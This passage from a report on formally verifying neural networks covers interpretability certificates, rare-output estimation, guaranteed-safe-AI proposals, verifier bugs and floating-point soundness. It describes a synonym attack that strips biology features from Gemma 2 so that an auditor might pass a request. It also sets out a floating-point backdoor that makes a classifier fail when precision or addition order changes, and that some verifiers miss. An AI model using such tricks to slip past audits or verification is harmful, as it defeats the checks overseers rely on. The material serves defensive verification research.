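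Ideally, the region would start as a set of synonyms at the input and pass through the whole model, but current bounds become too loose for this. Ladner and Althoff instead run the model on reworded sentences, record each layer's input values, and start a new region around those values. The proof for a layer therefore assumes that the earlier layers produce values inside its region.

For the first layer's sparse autoencoder, the proven δ is below 1, though rewording a sentence can change the model's own values by about as much. The difference grows in later layers. The attacks also find larger differences there, so loose bounds can't be the only reason. A proof typically took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder on whole sets of inputs reduced the provable δ by about 90%. But of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the top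 20 for every point in the region. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changes in 21% of cases when one word is replaced by a synonym.

In one example, a request to "culture a sample" activates features about biology in Google's model Gemma 2, and those features disappear after what Ladner and Althoff describe as a minor synonym attack. An auditor relying on them might let the request through. However, Ladner and Althoff found the altered values by a gradient search inside the region, not by running the model on a reworded sentence. As with SafeNLP's counterexamples, there may be no text that produces those values.

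One proposal for covering the whole model is to prove, for each layer, that its outputs stay inside the region assumed for the next. At layer 6, the regions that can be handled are still about five times too small.

### Where an attention head looks

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies statements about attention itself, such as which token gets the largest weight from a head. The method lets every number in every embedding change by up to ε and checks whether the same token still gets the largest weight. It stores the scores as polynomials. For example, if a query and a key both equal some x between −1 and 1, it can represent their product as x², which is never negative, whereas plain intervals would allow values down to −1.

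The table shows the share of cases certified on the smallest GPT-2 with ε = 0.001. The last row is the share in which an attack failed to change the top token, which is the most any method could certify.

| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Intervals | 52.3% | 26.9% |
| CROWN | 43.5% | 0.2% |
| Upper limit from attacks | 72.7% | 78.1% |

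The method took about 5 seconds per sample for the first layer and 22 for the second. On a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, with ε halved, it took 45 minutes for the second layer and certified 41.1%, while the attacks put the upper limit at 90.9%.

Such checks can distinguish between heads that seem to behave alike. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend from the second occurrence of a name to the first. In 60 test sentences with ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified one head in every sentence and the other in only one. At ε = 0.001, the first head passed in 95% of the sentences and the second in none.

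They also tested the whole model on 50 samples, with ε = 0.002. The predicted next token stayed ahead of the other 19 most likely tokens in 45 samples (90%), and ahead of every other token in the vocabulary in 20 (40%). They know of no earlier result of this kind for a model of this size.

Beyond the first layer, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation, estimates the error by sampling, and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. The resulting certificates aren't strict proofs, because the true error can be larger than the largest error in the sample. Attacks overturned two results certified with a factor of 1.5. The whole-model results for GPT-2 use a factor of 2, and no attack has broken them so far. A provable limit on the error exists, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate, which would make most certificates impossible.

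The regions are also very small. An ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so each region contains only the original sentence. The result therefore concerns numerical stability and covers no other input that a user could type. Zhang and colleagues certified some much larger regions that contain five paraphrases, but only for the first layer of BERT-tiny, a far smaller model.

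### Changing the model to suit the verifier

Image classifiers became easier to verify when developers trained them for it. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) went further and rebuilt a model the size of GPT-2. He replaced softmax and the activation function with piecewise-linear functions, removed layer normalisation, and swapped learned attention heads for short programs with fixed rules. The task was to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. A path with three connections was enough to give the right answer for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and the full set of checks took 67 seconds.

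One could check a fixed list of prompts simply by running the model on each one, as Somani acknowledges for a smaller model. The solver adds a guarantee about a continuous region by proving that the answer stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each of the numbers from which the model computes its final scores. The guarantee applies only to the rebuilt model. Even there, the result was hard to extend. Choosing the right closing bracket is almost the same task, but Somani needed all 144 attention heads to get it exactly right.

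Xie and Alanwar use models like Mamba rather than transformers. These models process text of any length with a state of fixed size. At each token, every number h in the state becomes a·h + u, where a is between 0 and 1 and both a and u depend on the input. This update doesn't mix the numbers in the state, so boxes avoid the wrapping effect that made them grow in the rotating example. If a is always 0.9 and u stays between −0.1 and 0.1, a state that starts at 0 never leaves the range from −1 to 1, however long the text is.

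Xie and Alanwar can certify an answer for any number of repetitions of a passage, and the computation needed doesn't depend on that number. They can also cover every text made from a given set of tokens, but the bounds are useful mainly when the set has a single token. Their models are small, and training for such certificates worked better for some than for others. On one task, minGRU, a simple design, kept more than 80% accuracy in every run, while Mamba fell below 78% in two runs out of three.

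### Outputs too rare to sample

Without a proof, a developer may still want to know how often a model produces a particular bad output, but plain sampling takes billions of runs when the output is very rare. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested ways to estimate such rates with far fewer runs. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction on random text. They measured the true rates, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, with about 4 billion runs, and gave each method about 65,000 runs.

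One approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs that are likely to cause the output and then corrects for the skewed sampling. Suppose the output appears only when three particular tokens occur at three positions, each with a chance of one in 1,000. The true rate is 10⁻⁹. If we instead draw each of these tokens half the time, one sample in eight triggers the output. Each of those samples is given a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the average over all samples is 10⁻⁹, the correct rate. The right tokens are hard to find. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to search for them. If the search misses some of the ways to cause the output, the estimate will usually be too low.

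The alternative is to extrapolate from ordinary samples. The program measures how far the chosen token's score falls below the highest score in each sample, fits a distribution to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap would shrink to zero. If the average gap is six standard deviations and the distribution is normal, the estimated rate is one in a billion. But if the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the fitted one, the true rate is about 25 times as high.

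Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and that both were more accurate than plain sampling. They scored the estimates with a formula that gives underestimates a larger penalty, so the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Neither approach gives a guaranteed upper limit, and they argued that stronger guarantees about the worst case will need new methods.

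Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied a related idea to much larger models in 2025. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test question and found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. This let them forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The forecasts assume that users will ask the same kind of questions as the testers.

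### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger part in AI safety. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, who worked on the first adversarial examples. In their terms, a guaranteed safe system needs three components:

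- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which provides a proof, open to inspection by others, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can limit the probability of harm instead of being a certainty. The drone controller is a small example of this scheme. The drone's equations of motion are the world model, and the requirement that V falls is the specification.

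Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two components for the harms that matter most. The same instructions for growing bacteria may help a student or a terrorist, so no condition on the text alone can separate the two cases. One could train a classifier to recognise harmful text and prove that it approves every output of the language model, but the classifier would make mistakes and have adversarial examples of its own. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. In his view, guarantees can at best cover rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods.

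Supporters reply that an incomplete world model can still be useful. It can include a range of possibilities wherever the facts are uncertain, as engineers do when they add a disturbance to a drone's equations. If the system then observes something outside that range, a monitor can switch it to a safer mode. This answer is reasonable for a power grid or a factory, where people have measured most of what matters. It is much less convincing for the effects of a conversation on a person, because almost nothing could be proved from a range wide enough to include everything that person might do.

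Another reply is to prove properties of what the AI system produces instead of the neural network itself. An AI system can write a program or a plan together with a proof that it meets a specification, and a small, trusted program can check the proof. This avoids the need to find bounds for attention, and the AI system can be any size. For example, Gu and colleagues had a language model propose formulas and a solver check them, and Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write their proofs in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The approach is practical for software with clear requirements, but it doesn't help with a chatbot's advice, because there is no agreed specification to check the advice against.

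## Verifiers that give wrong answers: checking the checkers

A false proof can go unnoticed if no other verifier finds a counterexample, particularly on the hardest instances. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks and hid 206 counterexamples in them. A verifier that reports a proof for a region with a hidden counterexample must have a bug.

The SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers, but most tools find its counterexamples with a quick search and so never run their proof-constructing code on those instances. To test that code, SoundnessBench needs counterexamples that a quick search misses.

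### Planting a counterexample

The networks sort lists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers into two classes. Zhou and colleagues made each one as follows:

1. They drew 20 random inputs, gave each a random class, and put a box around each, extending 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction. The boxes don't overlap.
2. In ten of the boxes they chose a point near a corner, where every value differs from the centre's by at least 98% of the permitted change. This point was to become the counterexample.
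3. They trained the network on the sum of two losses. One pushes the wrong class ahead at the planted points, but only by 0.01. The other is adversarial training over all 20 boxes.
4. They attacked the finished network with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 gradient steps each, and with a standard collection of other attacks. They kept a planted counterexample only if all of these attacks missed it.

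The two losses conflict, and training failed without two precautions. Zhou and colleagues limited how far the wrong class could lead, because without a limit attacks found most of the planted points. They also kept the attacks from the last 300 rounds, because a network trained only on the newest attack in each round lost what it had learned from earlier ones, and attacks then found every planted point.

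The result is a tiny pocket of wrong answers. In one network with 25 inputs and boxes extending 0.5 in each direction, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. A cube-shaped pocket extending that far in each direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the box's volume.

### Which verifiers failed

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou, with 100 seconds per instance.

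| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | two with average pooling | bug in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | the same two | the same bug |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | one with tanh, two vision transformers | unknown |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | | |
| PyRAT | 0 | | |

An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of the values inside it. With a window two values wide, the list 1, 3, 5, 7 becomes 2, 6 if the window moves two places at a time, and 2, 4, 6 if it moves one. The library auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning for networks where the window moved by a different distance. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

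α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are separate programs from different universities, and their agreement would normally count as evidence. Here they agreed because both computed their bounds with auto_LiRPA. SuperSimple uses the same library, so even three matching answers can amount to one.

In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark, but these later turned out to be unsound. Its developers suspected a problem in how it works with the optimiser Gurobi. In 2026, ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200 on the same benchmark, which is similar enough to raise concern.

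A clean record on SoundnessBench is only limited evidence that a verifier is sound. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou proved nothing on the average-pooling networks, even for boxes without a planted counterexample, so they had little opportunity to produce a false proof there. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the networks. When the modified verifiers discarded a random share of their new subproblems, the first false proof appeared only once that share reached 38% to 45%, so a verifier that lost a third of them would have passed. This is probably because each split replaces one subproblem with two, so the list keeps growing and the verifier runs out of time before it can claim anything.

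The 2026 competition used a new version with two networks and 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the instances, so the best search could now find many of the hidden counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues had expected this and suggested retraining the networks against stronger attacks as those attacks appear.

Other checks take less computation. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether its internal values stay within the bounds the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds reveals an error even if the verifier's final answer is right. But this method catches only errors that show up on the sampled inputs, and ACT itself received ten penalties in 2026.

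### A property that is true on paper and false on the computer

Rounding can make a verifier give a wrong answer even if its code has no bugs. Proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it in *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. This format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but the next is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result that is rounded back to 16,777,216.

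Take a network with one input x between 0.5 and 1 and the output

y = x + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216.

The property is y ≥ 0.5.

| How the computer calculates y | Result | Property |
|---|---|---|
| exactly | x | holds |
| 32 bits, from left to right | 0 | fails for every input |
| 32 bits, the two large numbers first | x | holds |
| 64 bits, from left to right | x, to within 0.000000002 | holds |

Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, and rounding usually changes their outputs very little. Rounding matters when an output is extremely close to its limit, or when someone deliberately exploits it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs to an already trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

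### Rounding outwards

Verifiers use floating-point numbers too, so their bounds can be slightly too tight. The standard remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For example, when x = 1, the sum x + 16,777,216 lies between the representable numbers 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 gives bounds of 0 and 2, which include both the exact answer, 1, and the computer's answer, 0.

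But suppose the verifier adds the two large numbers first. They cancel exactly, so it gets 1 for both limits. This is correct for the real-number network but wrong for a computer that adds from left to right. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that limits rounded outward always contain the exact result, but are guaranteed to contain the computer's result only if the verifier adds in a suitable order, such as the one the computer uses. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would still give the real-number network's result.

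The order of addition is hard to know because it depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and it can change from one run to the next. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as starting with the largest number, don't always give the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

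They also used the problem to build an attack. They added neurons that compute sums like the one above to a handwritten-digit classifier with 98% accuracy. If the sum differs from the usual result, a hidden switch makes the network give wrong answers, and its accuracy falls to 0.11%. One version got almost every digit wrong when a graphics processor handled the images one at a time, but 98% right when the same processor handled them in batches of ten.

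All eight verifiers they tested detected that version. None detected a version triggered by a change between 32-bit and 64-bit precision, or the hardest of the versions triggered by the order of additions. The last result is more a warning than a practical attack, because none of the eight combinations of hardware, software and batch size they tried triggered the hidden behaviour. The change of precision is a real danger for anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted source in 64 bits and then runs it in 32.

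### What floating-point soundness costs

A textbook bound on rounding error holds for every order of addition. Adding n numbers in 32-bit floating point gives an error of at most about n·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For a neuron that adds 1,000 terms of size 1, the bound is about 0.06, far more than the typical error. A verifier that allowed for this much error at every neuron would fail to prove many properties it could otherwise prove.

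Users may also have to choose between floating-point soundness and a large gain in speed. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their tool. Kaulen and colleagues report that it ran on a machine without a graphics processor in the 2025 competition. In 2026 it used one, and its developers now make the claim only for calculations on ordinary processors.

The alternative is to restrict the deployed network. If engineers fix the hardware, the precision and the order of every addition, a verifier can follow the same steps and round its bounds outwards. This is more realistic for an aircraft computer than for a cloud service. Engineers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit.

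### Wrong results in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list 1,135 penalties in the main track under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample.

| Tool | Count | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17, including 661 on SafeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | SafeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | SafeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
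| ACT | 10 | Dist Shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN (image generators) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The heading covers two very different faults. A false proof could lead someone to use an unsafe network, while a correct "violated" with an unusable counterexample mainly wastes time. Agate's penalties seem to be mostly of the second kind. Its author, David Shriver, blames a "last minute bug" in the code that prepares counterexamples for output, which he says he has since fixed. The results are consistent with his explanation. Agate received 661 penalties on SafeNLP, where 662 properties are false, and the organisers didn't accept any of its counterexamples on any benchmark.

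Ladner and colleagues do not give causes for the other tools' penalties. NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on SafeNLP and its 573 accepted counterexamples add up to 659, close to the 662 false properties, so it too may have submitted faulty counterexamples. But false proofs on those 86 instances would give the same total. α,β-CROWN's only penalty could also have come from either kind of error. Without it, the tool would have placed first on a benchmark that its own team had proposed.

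### When a counterexample counts

In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the specification, which could make a true property look false. For example, the largest output of the small network is 2, so the property y ≤ 2.00005 is true. But an input with y = 2 comes within 0.00005 of violating it, so it could be accepted as a counterexample, as could an input slightly outside the square. One tool could then prove the property while another "refuted" it, and both would be right under the rules.

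In 2026 the organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the same software, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor. The input has to lie within its limits exactly. What happens next depends on the output:

- If it breaks the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points, and any tool that claimed a proof gets a penalty.
- If it falls short by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points, but doesn't count against a proof.
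- If it falls short by more, the tool that submitted it gets a penalty.

For y ≤ 2.00005, a tool still earns its points whether it submits x1 = 1 or proves the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The alternative would penalise tools for rounding differences they can't control. The fixed software makes the decision repeatable, but it also uses floating-point arithmetic, so its result for a borderline input may differ from the exact one.

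### Proofs that a small program can check

Users would need to trust a verifier much less if it output its proof. For branch and bound, the proof consists of the tree of splits and, for each leaf, a *certificate* that it contains no counterexample.

The certificates rest on Farkas' lemma. It states that a list of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to something impossible, such as 0 ≤ −1. In the small network, y = 2·x1 when both neurons are on. A counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would then have to satisfy

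- −2·x1 ≤ −2.5
- x1 ≤ 1.

The first line plus twice the second gives 0 ≤ −0.5, so the certificate is the pair of numbers 1 and 2. The complete proof has three leaves:

| Leaf | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| both on | −2·x1 ≤ −2.5; x1 ≤ 1 | 1, 2 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| only the first on | −x1 − x2 ≤ −2.5; x1 ≤ 1; x2 ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| first off | −h2 ≤ −2.5; h2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1; x1 ≤ 1; −x2 ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

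The checker checks that every split includes both "on" and "off", that each inequality follows from the network and the region, and that the sums are right. It doesn't have to choose splits or search for multipliers, so it can be short and use exact fractions. In the last row, it must also check the upper line for the second neuron, which depends on that neuron's limits.

Omri Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022 and reported that it succeeded in nearly all their ACAS Xu tests with little overhead. NeuralSAT's developers have since proposed a proof format meant for different verifiers. Zhou and colleagues point out that proofs from one verifier don't show whether other verifiers are sound.

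Proof size limits this approach. Reluplex averaged 1,240 splits per network for property 3, which gives about as many leaves. With roughly 1,000 inequalities per leaf, the proof would contain over a million multipliers, or about ten megabytes, which is easy to store. But the 22-hour proof for the quadrotor had 1.1 billion subproblems, perhaps half of them leaves, so even 100 multipliers per leaf would make more than 50 billion numbers. The competition doesn't yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal.

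A checker also has to interpret the network correctly. If it had the same average-pooling error as auto_LiRPA, it would approve the same false proofs. The certificates also assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. A checker would correctly accept a proof that x + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 is at least 0.5, even though a computer adding from left to right in 32-bit floating point would always return 0.
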